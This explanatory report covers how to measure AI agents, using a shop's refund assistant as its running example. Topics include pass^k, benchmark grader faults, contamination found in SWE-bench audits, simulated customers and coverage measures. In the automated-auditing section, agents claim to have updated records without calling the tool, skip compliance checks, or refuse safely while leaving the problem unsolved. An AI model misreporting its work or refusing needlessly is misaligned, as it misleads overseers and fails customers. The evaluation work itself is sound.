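More trials per task reduce only the part of the variance that is divided by K. For example, if the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, running two trials per task instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and running four cuts it by half. No number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds in this example, so the shop needs more tasks to reduce it further.

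The same problem arises when different tasks are closely related, such as ten rewordings of one kettle request. Miller accounted for such groups in real results from Anthropic's models and found that the simple formula had understated the standard error. The corrected standard error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, and 1.10 times as large on another reading test.

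Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness to make testing easier, unless the shop will also run the assistant that way. A task that the assistant passes 60% of the time might always pass in the test, while customers would still be using a version that fails it 40% of the time.

### pass@k and pass^k

Repeated trials can also answer two questions that an average can't. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose that each trial of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k trials succeed with probability p × p × …, k times, so:

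pass^k = pᵏ

Each trial fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. In every other case, at least one succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a success rate of 75% and three trials, pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%, while pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. With ten trials, pass^10 is below 6% and pass@10 is almost 100%.

pass@k fits work in which one success is enough and somebody can recognise it. A programmer can ask for five versions of a function, run them all and keep one that works. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect the right result every time. The refund assistant clearly belongs here. If it sends the kettle money to a stranger on Monday, getting the same request right on Tuesday doesn't bring the money back.

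Independence is a reasonable assumption for separate, clean trials of one task, whose success rate is fixed, but it doesn't justify applying the formula to the average for a whole file. If the assistant always passes three quarters of the tasks and never passes the rest, its average, pass^3 and pass@3 are all 75%, because repeating a task never changes its result. The shop should work out pass^k for each task and then average the results. Applying the formula to the overall average instead gives the lowest pass^k possible for that average.

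When a task has few trials, cubing its pass rate tends to overestimate pass^3. If the assistant passes 8 of 10 trials, cubing 80% gives 51%. A better estimate is the share of possible groups of three trials in which all three succeeded, which is 56 of 120, or 47%.

### Faults in the grader

Much of a low score can come from the test. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 78% when the team replaced its standard harness, built to compare models fairly, with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. Correcting nine tasks raised the score to 95%. The team accepted answers to eight of them after checking by hand and dropped the ninth because the data it needed was no longer online.

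Some of the errors came from the range of answers the grader accepted. To allow for rounding and random variation, the team had run each task by hand three times and calculated the range from those runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had zero width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error.

Nobody noticed the grader's mistakes while the models were weak. The best accuracy was around 20% when the team built CORE-Bench, so genuine failures hid them. The same could happen with the shop's own file. Suppose 8 of its 200 tasks reject correct answers. When the assistant passes 60% of the file, those 8 are a tenth of its 80 failures. At 88%, they are a third of the 24 failures. At 96%, they could be all 8 remaining failures, and engineers who keep trying to fix the assistant would be wasting their time.

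Only 17 points of the rise came from correcting errors in the test's tasks. The rest came from using Claude Code, which doesn't help every model. The earlier Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in the standard harness than in Claude Code.

### Saturation and leaked answers

A test is *saturated* when the system passes nearly every task that can be passed. A saturated test can still reveal that something has broken, but it can show almost no improvement. Qodo, a company that makes code review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its tests used short, single-step tasks. According to Anthropic, those tests missed the model's gains on longer, more complex work, and Qodo built new tests to measure those gains. If the refund assistant reaches 98% on the shop's file, the shop should keep the file for regression testing and write harder tasks to measure progress.

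A high score can also mean that the answers were in the system's training data, which is called *contamination*. Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text and code, which may include a public benchmark's questions and sometimes its solutions. A solution in the training data can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't memorised it completely.

The shop's private file is unlikely to be in anyone's training data, but its tasks can still leak into the assistant's instructions. If an engineer copies failed tasks there as worked examples, the pass rate will rise even if the assistant is no better with new requests. The shop can prevent this by keeping some tasks away from the people who write the instructions.

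### OpenAI's two audits

SWE-bench Verified, the standard measure of AI coding ability for much of 2024 to 2026, had all of these faults. In each of its 500 problems, a model gets a real bug report or request from an open-source project and has to change the code to address it. The change counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests, which the model can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version, three to a problem, and removed the bad ones.

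By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the cause was the models or the problems, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

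The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a detail the description didn't mention. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The description of one problem covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

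OpenAI picked these 138 problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 of them were faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time.

Models could exceed that limit if they had memorized the answers, and OpenAI found signs that they had. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that was missing from the description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from a later release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini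 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number. This is good evidence of contamination, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI designed to limit leaks of test tasks into training data. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, says that the 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences should discourage developers from training on them, and that another 276 tasks come from private code.

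OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months later, after estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit of these tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. After AI agents investigated these in detail, a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

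This time, some faults made tasks too easy, because the tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers called this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. A model that solved every sound task and passed every task with weak tests would score about 75% on the engineers' count, or 77% on the agents', but the best reported score was already higher. Some models must therefore have passed tasks whose tests demanded unstated details or whose instructions were misleading, whether by guessing well, following the project's habits closely or remembering the solution.

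### Where the coding benchmarks stand now

Developers still publish scores on both benchmarks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic included such scores when they announced GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with notes about possible memorisation. Some announcements also include scores on private benchmarks that nobody outside the company can check. For example, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its own coding test without describing the test's contents.

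Scores on SWE-Bench Pro now depend heavily on who ran the test. In autumn 2026, Morph, a software vendor that tracks these scores, listed a top score of 61.5% among models that Scale AI had run in one standard harness. The highest score reported by a developer was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5. These are different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the harness. But a buyer would learn very little from comparing a score on one list with a score on the other.

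CORE-Bench's team has declared its benchmark solved and planned to open a second set of papers it had kept in reserve. For coding, companies are building harder replacements. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, uses larger tasks and criteria for whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, since code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to them. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These figures are weighted averages over many criteria, not pass rates, and a solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero.

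A harder benchmark will also saturate, and it may have faults that show up only with stronger models. Ganhotra therefore wants every published score to come with an audit trail that states how people checked the tasks, any unstated requirements in the tests, what the benchmark's makers did about leaks, and how the models score on the cleanest tasks alone. OpenAI's audits don't go that far. Ganhotra notes that the company published its overall finding on SWE-Bench Pro but not its verdict on each task, so other people can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores.

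## Running simulations and measuring what they cover

Each task in the shop's fixed file begins with a complete request. A simulation can include customers who, like real ones, forget the order number, answer a question the assistant didn't ask, or bring up a second item after the first refund has gone through.

### The parts of a simulation

A simulation needs a world with a *state*, which is everything in it that can change during a trial. The shop's simulated world would be a copy of its order database, which records who bought the kettle, when it arrived and what the shop has already paid back. The assistant reads and changes this state only through its tools. For τ-bench's mock shop, Yao and colleagues created 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and wrote seven tools that change the database and eight that don't. They built some of the shop's rules into the tools, which return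 an error when a call breaks one of those rules. The assistant has to apply the other rules itself.

The simulated customer, a second language model, sees the chat but not the assistant's tool calls, as a real customer would. The final check of the database works only if the customer's private instructions allow a single correct result. If they don't specify which card should receive the money, the simulated customer may pick a different one in each trial. Yao and colleagues looked for such ambiguities by running every retail task at least 40 times and checking the ones that rarely or never succeeded.

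The simulated customer can also depart from clear instructions. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, the successor to τ-bench, had annotators review conversations for this. In the mock shop, the simulated customer made a mistake in 40% of conversations, and in 12% the mistake made the task impossible to complete. The error rates were lower in a new set of tasks about phone support, at 16% and 6%. There, the simulated customer had a mock phone with tools of its own. If the assistant asked whether airplane mode was on, the customer could look instead of making up an answer. The refund shop could do something similar by giving its simulated customers a copy of the order confirmation. (Even a simulated customer that makes no mistakes may be easier to deal with than a real one, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*.)

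Testers can also remove part of a simulation to find out what causes failures. Barres and colleagues removed the customer from the phone tasks and let the assistant operate the phone itself. The success rate was 18 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini. Many of the original failures therefore came from having to guide the customer, not from misunderstanding the fault.

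### One τ-bench trial

In one of τ-bench's retail tasks, the simulated customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange two items from the same order. He wants a keyboard with clicky switches, and will give up the backlight if he has to, and a thermostat that works with Google Home. His instructions also say that he wants everything dealt with in one go. The mock shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the assistant has to collect all the items before it calls the exchange tool. GPT-4o attempted the task in 2024, and the trial went like this:

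1. Rossi said he wanted to make a couple of exchanges. The assistant asked for his email address, which he didn't want to share, so it found his account from his name and postcode.
2. He described the keyboard. The assistant looked up the order and the stock, found that the exact model was unavailable and offered two others. He chose the one without a backlight.
3. The assistant listed the details and asked him to confirm. He did, and the assistant called the exchange tool for the keyboard alone. This changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested".
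4. Rossi brought up the thermostat. The assistant found a suitable one and he confirmed again, but the tool returned an error, because it accepts only delivered orders. The assistant passed the case to a human.

The final database contained one exchange instead of two, so the trial failed. The assistant had made its mistake in the third step, well before the error appeared. It had the policy, and Rossi had mentioned more than one exchange at the start. Someone reading only the chat could easily have blamed the shop's software. Rossi approved the single exchange, but Yao and colleagues point out that real customers don't know a shop's rules either, and think the assistant should be able to handle this.

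Comparing databases has limits too. It would have passed an assistant that exchanged both items without asking Rossi to confirm, even though the policy requires confirmation. The stored result can also be wrong. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a Princeton University page about the benchmark's airline tasks, warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, such as incorrect answers or contradictory policies. In 2026 Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released corrections to the airline, retail and phone tasks. Many of the corrections were based on audits by outsiders.

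### What driving simulation contributes

Rossi's trial tested one situation, in which a polite customer asked for two exchanges and the tools worked. The shop needs to decide which other situations to simulate. Developers of self-driving cars have long had the same problem. NIST's *Autonomous Systems Assurance* lists things a car must deal with, including lighting, rain, fog, pedestrians, animals, road markings and signs.

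Engineers often judge tests of ordinary software by the share of the code that the tests ran. This tells them little about a neural network, which runs much the same code whether or not there is a child in the road. NIST says that measuring coverage of input conditions may be the only way to evaluate whether an autonomous system was tested adequately.

The UN adopted international rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed rules, manufacturers must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and write a safety case, a documented argument that the system can safely do all of the driving. UN News (2026) adds that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, so a manufacturer can't just report its simulated mileage.

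A draft guidance document for these rules, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, covers three kinds of situation that the shop can copy. In a nominal situation, everything is normal, as when a buyer returns a kettle on day 12. A critical situation might involve a stranger who has found the order number, and a failure situation might involve a broken payment tool. The guidance also covers the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions a system is meant to work in. A car's domain might be motorways in daylight, and the assistant's might be refund requests written in English. Every coverage figure is relative to a domain, so the shop should publish the domain with the figure.

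### Counting combinations and pairs

The shop lists the factors that could affect a conversation and gives each one a few values.

| Factor | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Unwanted item, broken item, wrong item, missing part, several items, one item from a set | 6 |
| Customer's mood | Calm, confused, angry | 3 |
| Payment tool | Works, responds late, fails | 3 |
| Who is asking | The buyer, someone else | 2 |
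| What the policy says about the order | Pay, refuse, hand over to staff | 3 |

The earlier list of 216 situations used facts from the order record, such as days since delivery. This list groups those facts by the result they lead to. The last factor describes the order regardless of who is asking, so a stranger asking about an order marked "pay" should still get nothing.

Tool failures are an easy factor to forget. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the tests that agent projects had written for their own harnesses, looking at points where the code chooses what to do next based on the model's output. Of the 51 such points that handled error recovery, the tests tried every outcome at only 9 (about 18%).

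The five factors give 6 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 324 combinations. The shop should then remove any that can't occur. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that runs on three operating systems, with three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. That makes 36 combinations, but a certain operating system, browser and network can't be used together. This removes two combinations, one for each database, and leaves 34.

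All 324 of the shop's combinations are possible. If the shop decided that staff must handle every request for several items, the values "pay" and "refuse" could no longer occur with "several items", which would make 36 combinations impossible. If the shop kept counting them, it could never reach 100% coverage.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the list grows, so testers often count pairs of values instead. "Angry customer" and "payment tool fails" are one pair, and any scenario that includes both exercises it, whatever the other three values are. To count the pairs, the shop multiplies the numbers of values for every two factors and adds the results:

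18 + 18 + 12 + 18 + 9 + 6 + 9 + 6 + 9 + 6 = 111

*Pairwise coverage* is the share of possible pairs that appear in at least one test. Suppose the shop writes 30 scenarios, and together they exercise 100 of the 111 pairs:

Pairwise coverage = 100/111 ≈ 90%

Coverage of full combinations = 30/324 ≈ 9%

Both figures are correct and describe the same 30 scenarios. The shop should say which one it is reporting, because a reader who sees only "90% coverage" may think the shop has tried nearly everything.

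Counting pairs can make sense because many faults in ordinary software depend on only one or two factors. Qin and colleagues cite studies of fault reports from several software projects, which showed that testing every pair would have found over 70% of the faults and testing every group of three about 90%. They also compared 295,624 sets of tests for eight open-source projects and found that a set's coverage of value combinations was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults.

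These results may not carry over to language models. An assistant can fail because of how a customer phrases the seventh message, and phrasing isn't one of the shop's factors. The shop can use pairs to spread out its scenarios, but that doesn't mean it has found 70% of the assistant's faults.

The shop can cover all 111 pairs with 18 carefully chosen scenarios. It can't use fewer, because the six requests and three moods form 18 pairs and each scenario can cover only one of them. The 30 scenarios that reached 90% were therefore far from the most efficient choice.

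Covering every pair of values instead of every combination saves more runs as the number of factors grows. Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs, and fewer than 20 scenarios can cover every pair. For the shop's five factors, running every combination might be simpler. Barres and colleagues paid about 14.5 cents per conversation in 2025, with GPT-4.1 playing both the assistant and the customer. At that price, running all 324 combinations ten times would cost about $470.

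The shop would need a program to write that many scenarios. Barres and colleagues wrote one that combined small parts into phone tasks. Each part consisted of a problem, its solution and a check that the problem was gone. They grouped parts that couldn't occur together, and the program took at most one part from each of 15 groups. It then checked that the solution steps solved the combined task, and that the task wasn't solved before the last step. The program produced 2,285 tasks, and they selected 114 with a balanced mix of issues and difficulty levels.

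### Gaps behind a high coverage figure

The 11 missing pairs may matter more than the 100 that the shop tested. If one of them is "someone else" with "pay", the shop has never tested a stranger asking for money that the shop owes the buyer. The shop should publish the missing pairs next to the percentage.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei use a stricter measure in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, counting two factors as covered only if the tests include every pair of their values. The shop's five factors form ten pairs. Nine of these are fully covered if all 11 missing value pairs involve the same two factors, but none are if the missing value pairs are spread across all ten. So the shop's 90% coverage could be anywhere from 0% to 90% on this measure.

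Kuhn and colleagues measured how well 7,489 tests for spacecraft software covered combinations of values across 82 variables. Engineers had written the tests carefully, but without trying to cover combinations. For 82% of the possible pairs of variables, the tests included every pair of values. That is fairly good coverage, but for the other 18%, at least one pair of values was missing.

No coverage measure accounts for a factor that nobody listed. Suppose a clerk points out that some customers pay with a gift card, or split the payment between a gift card and a bank card. The shop adds "payment method" to its list, with three values. Each of these can occur with any of the 17 existing values, which makes 51 new pairs and 162 in total. The customer paid by bank card in all 30 scenarios, so the scenarios cover at most 17 of the new pairs. Coverage falls from 90% to at most 117/162, or about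 72%, although neither the tests nor the assistant has changed.

Missing factors can also make results look better than they should. τ-bench consisted of typed conversations for most of its history, until Sierra built a voice version and used it to test agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agents completed between 31% and 51% of tasks with clean audio and no interruptions, but between 26% and 38% with accents, background noise, poor connections and callers who interrupted. A company that tested its phone assistant only with clean recordings would have missed this drop, even if its tests fully covered every factor on its list.

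### Success by scenario

Coverage doesn't measure success either. Kuhn and colleagues point out that testers can calculate it before they run the system. If the assistant failed in every conversation, the shop's pairwise coverage would still be 90%.

Suppose the shop now runs each of its 30 scenarios ten times, and 231 of the 300 conversations succeed, or 77%. Two very different assistants could get this result. One might succeed seven or eight times out of ten in every scenario, because it makes occasional slips everywhere. The other might have these results:

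| Successes out of ten | Scenarios | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 |
| 7 | 4 | 28 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 231 |

The shop's assistant is the second one. In all five scenarios that always fail, the buyer is owed a refund and the payment tool responds late. The assistant treats the delay as a failure and sends the money again. An engineer can probably fix this single fault, for example by making the assistant check for an earlier payment before it retries. For the first assistant, the engineers would have to look for many smaller causes, and the overall 77% doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

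The fault depends on three values at once: the buyer, a refund that is due and a late payment tool. A set of scenarios could cover all 111 pairs of values without putting those three together. The shop found the fault because its scenarios happened to include that combination.

Results for a single scenario are rough, though. Seven successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The shop shouldn't rank scenarios by small differences, but it can group them by factor:

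| Payment tool | Scenarios | Successful conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 10 | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| Responds late | 10 | 47 of 100 | 47% |
| Fails | 10 | 84 of 100 | 84% |

Barres and colleagues also reported their results in groups. GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the phone tasks overall, but almost none of those that needed more than seven actions. They gave some simulated customers a personality. The assistants generally did better with a patient 41-year-old office administrator than with an anxious 64-year-old retired librarian who found technical terms confusing. The assistants did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse, when the customer had no described personality, so leaving the personality blank did not simulate an average customer.

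The report should also name the model that played the customer. When *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) changed only that model, the same assistant's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to 9 points.

### Equal weights and real frequencies

The 77% gives every scenario the same weight, so a late payment tool counts as much as a working one. In real use, the tool nearly always works. Suppose the shop's records show that it works in 98% of conversations, responds late in 1.5% and fails in 0.5%. *Exposure weighting* multiplies each success rate by how often the situation occurs:

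(0.98 × 100%) + (0.015 × 47%) + (0.005 × 84%) ≈ 99.1%

The same 300 conversations therefore give a success rate of 77% or 99%, depending on the weights. The equal-weight figure is an average over the scenarios the shop chose to write. If the engineers add ten more scenarios with a late payment tool, it will probably fall, though customers will notice no difference. The weighted figure estimates the success rate customers will experience, as long as the frequencies are right.

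The calculation weights only the payment tool and treats the ten scenarios within each row as equally common, which they may not be. Half of the late-tool scenarios involve a buyer who is owed a refund, but most real customers who ask for a refund are probably owed one. If so, the assistant would pay twice in well over half of the conversations with a late tool. For a better estimate, the shop would need to know how often each combination of values occurs, not just each value. Its records also come from conversations with human clerks, and customers may ask an assistant for different things.

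Published benchmarks involve the same choice. In 2024, GPT-4o passed 61.2% of τ-bench's retail tasks and 35.2% of its airline tasks. Yao and colleagues gave the two domains equal weight and reported an average of 48.2%. The benchmark had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so weighting every task equally would have given 53.3%. Neither average is an estimate of GPT-4o's pass rate at a particular company, whose customers may make very different requests.

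The shop should report both figures, using the equal-weight results to find weak spots and the weighted rate to estimate how many clerks it will need to correct the assistant's mistakes. It should not use either to decide whether a rare but serious failure is acceptable. If 10,000 customers a month use the assistant, the payment tool will respond late about 150 times. If only half of those conversations end in a double payment of $40, the shop will lose $3,000 a month even though the weighted success rate is 99%. Attempts by strangers to collect someone else's refund may be rarer still, and would hardly affect the weighted rate. Such cases fall under the separate limit the shop sets before testing.

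### Automated auditing

People who write a catalogue of scenarios tend to include the situations they already worry about. In *automated auditing*, one model creates situations to probe another, continues the conversation and adapts its approach to the answers. Anthropic says it uses such agents to stress-test its models in long, adversarial conversations.

*Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a version in which experts do their work beforehand. They write traps for the tested agent, rules about which tool calls are mandatory, and instructions for several model graders, called jurors, which each judge from a different point of view. A model then leads the agent through a 50-turn conversation meant to make it fail. Bousetouane tested finance, healthcare and programming agents in 47 configurations with ten runs each, for a total of 23,500 turns. The scores are medians of each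 configuration's ten runs.

Bousetouane separately reports two kinds of result from the audits. Some failures, once found, can be verified from the record of tool calls without relying on a grader's opinion. For example, agents said they had updated a record without calling the tool that does it, or skipped a required compliance check. The jurors' scores are judgements, and they varied depending on which model did the evaluation. The audits also found agents that refused safely but left the customer's problem unsolved.

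Bousetouane reports that smaller models could expose failures in agents built on leading models, which would make audits cheaper. Bousetouane works for the company that makes the auditing software, so someone outside it needs to confirm the finding.

For the refund assistant, the shop could tell an auditing model to look for any conversation in which money goes to the wrong place. The auditor might try an order paid for with a gift card before any clerk thinks of that case. If the auditor plays a thief, the test is a form of red teaming, but it can also play an honest customer with an unusual order.

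The shop can't treat an auditor's results as a success rate for customers. If 30 out of 470 audits ended in a wrong payment, that wouldn't mean 6% of customers would get one, because the auditor was trying to cause failures and most customers aren't. The audits also don't come with a coverage figure, since the auditor doesn't work from a fixed list of situations, but the shop can sort the conversations by its own factors afterwards and count which pairs they covered. If a conversation doesn't fit the list, such as the one about the gift card, the shop can add a new factor.

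## Checking a simulation against real people and conditions

The 99% success rate the shop calculated for its assistant came entirely from conversations with simulated customers. The shop took the weights from real records, but it doesn't know whether real people would have got the same results in each scenario. To find out, it has to replace the simulated customer with real people and keep everything else the same.

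Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared simulated customers with real people on τ-bench. They recruited 451 people in the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave them the private instructions that the simulated customer normally gets. The participants covered all 165 retail and airline tasks, with three conversations per task. They chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2, ended the conversation when they thought the task was finished, and filled in a survey. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

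The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with real people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models simulating people, up to 77.8% of the time. The simulation with the highest success rate would have predicted about 22 failures per 100 conversations, compared with 36 with real people. Four of the 31 models were specially trained to imitate people, and the agent did worse with them than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

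### Why simulated customers were easier

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and, if available, the order number, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The lookup failed, and later the participant wasn't sure which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

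The same pattern appears in the totals for GPT-4o:

| Share of the customer's messages that… | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| had three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contained a polite phrase such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggested a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give more identifying details at the start and to accuse the agent less. People wrote things like "This is ridiculous", while the models often politely proposed something else. An agent tested only with such customers rarely has to ask for missing information or deal with anger. But the researchers counted these behaviours by matching words and phrases across all of the customer's messages, so a change of approach didn't necessarily follow a mistake by the agent.

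In a similar comparison, Seshadri and colleagues also found simulated customers about twice as polite as people. But the simulated customers wrote only slightly longer messages than people did, so the evidence for excess politeness is stronger than the evidence for excess length. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to decide who was at fault. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone for 49% of failures and the customer alone for 40%. With people, the figures were 24% and 62%. If the shop's engineers read only simulated failures, they may focus on the assistant's tool calls and overlook how it handles a customer who has misunderstood something.

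### When the automatic check and the customer disagree

τ-bench's automatic check decided which conversations counted towards the 63.6%, and the participants often disagreed with it. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. In 33% of those that passed, they said that it had failed or only partly succeeded. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were almost the same whether the conversation had passed or not.

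Both the check and the customers can be wrong, since some of τ-bench's stored answers are incorrect and customers can't always tell whether an agent followed the policy. Refusals add to the disagreement, because refusing a refund on day 45 is a success for the shop but leaves the customer without the money. When participants reported that a policy had blocked their request and the agent had explained this clearly, 81% of the conversations passed the check.

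A simulated customer's ratings aren't a reliable substitute for people's. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey, its ratings of the agent were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance, but slightly lower for task completion. *GAUGE* (2026), an audit of evaluations that combine simulated users with AI judges, also found that the satisfaction score did not track task success.

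### Calibration error

A simulation can get the average success rate nearly right and still be wrong about most kinds of task. Seshadri and colleagues measure this with a *calibration error*. They group tasks by difficulty and find the gap between the success rate with people and the rate with simulated customers in each group. They then average the gaps, ignoring whether the simulation was too high or too low:

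Calibration error = w₁|p₁ − s₁| + w₂|p₂ − s₂| + …

Here p is the success rate with people in a group, s is the rate with simulated customers, and w is the group's share of the conversations with people. Suppose the refund shop gets these results:

| Difficulty | Share of people's conversations | Success with simulated customers | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
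| Medium | 30% | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Hard | 20% | 30% | 45% | 15 points |

Calibration error = (0.5 × 5) + (0.3 × 20) + (0.2 × 15) = 11.5 points

The overall success rate was 77.5% with simulated customers and 72% with people. The gap was only 5.5 points because the simulation underestimated success on hard requests, which offset part of its overestimate on the others.

The real study also found a small gap in the average success rate and larger gaps at individual difficulty levels. Seshadri and colleagues ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then grouped the tasks by whether they succeeded in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of runs. They chose three tasks from each of these six levels, so the average simulated success rate across the 18 tasks was 50%. With participants in the US as customers, the same agent succeeded 45.2% of the time,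 less than 5 points lower, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks that had always failed in simulation, and with only 39.0% on tasks at the 60% level.

Some of the gap at the extremes is probably chance. A task that failed five times out of five may have done so partly through bad luck, and would tend to do better in new runs, even with simulated customers. Chance also inflates the calibration error, because random gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. A useful baseline is the error between one group of people and another. In Zhou and colleagues' study, which grouped tasks a little differently, this was 8.1 points, and most of the simulated customers had errors between 9 and 19 points. An error of 10 points would therefore be hard to tell from ordinary differences between groups of people, but an error of 30 would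 be a serious warning.

Seshadri and colleagues measured the 9-point spread between simulating models on all 115 retail tasks, not the 18 that people attempted. The success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If the shop upgrades its simulated customer and its assistant at the same time, it could easily credit the assistant with an improvement that came from the simulated customer.

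### Results for different groups of customers

Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 people in most groups. In the US, they compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

| US participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
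| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The simulated average success rate of 50% almost matched the real rate for speakers of Standard American English but was more than 10 points too high for AAVE speakers. The agent called the right tool with the wrong details in 39% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25% of those with Standard American English speakers. The difference in success remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But all the AAVE speakers were Black and all the others were White, so the effect of dialect can't be separated from other ways the two groups may differ.

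The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates were 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the differences between countries could easily be due to chance.

If the refund shop tests only with simulated customers, it could launch an assistant that works noticeably worse for some customers without any sign of this in its results. Adding dialect to the simulation may not help, because the simulating model might imitate the dialect badly. Seshadri and colleagues tried something similar by giving simulated customers a name and a city from each country. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, hardly changed for Nigeria and rose by 8.6 points for Kenya.

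### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine several comparisons in a *User-Sim Index*, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a simulated customer resembles people. It is the average of six scores. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, how the customer handles unclear points, and how the customer reacts to problems. Each of these is itself an average over several measured behaviours, and the score for one behaviour is:

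2 × the smaller value/(people's value + the model's value) × 100

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 2 × 15.3/(15.3 + 49.0) × 100, or about 48. Identical values would give 100. The fifth score is 100 minus the calibration error in points. The sixth measures how closely the model's survey ratings match people's ratings of the same conversations.

DeepSeek-V3.1 did best:

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3)/6 ≈ 76.0

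People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with other groups of people, so 92.7 is a more realistic target than 100.

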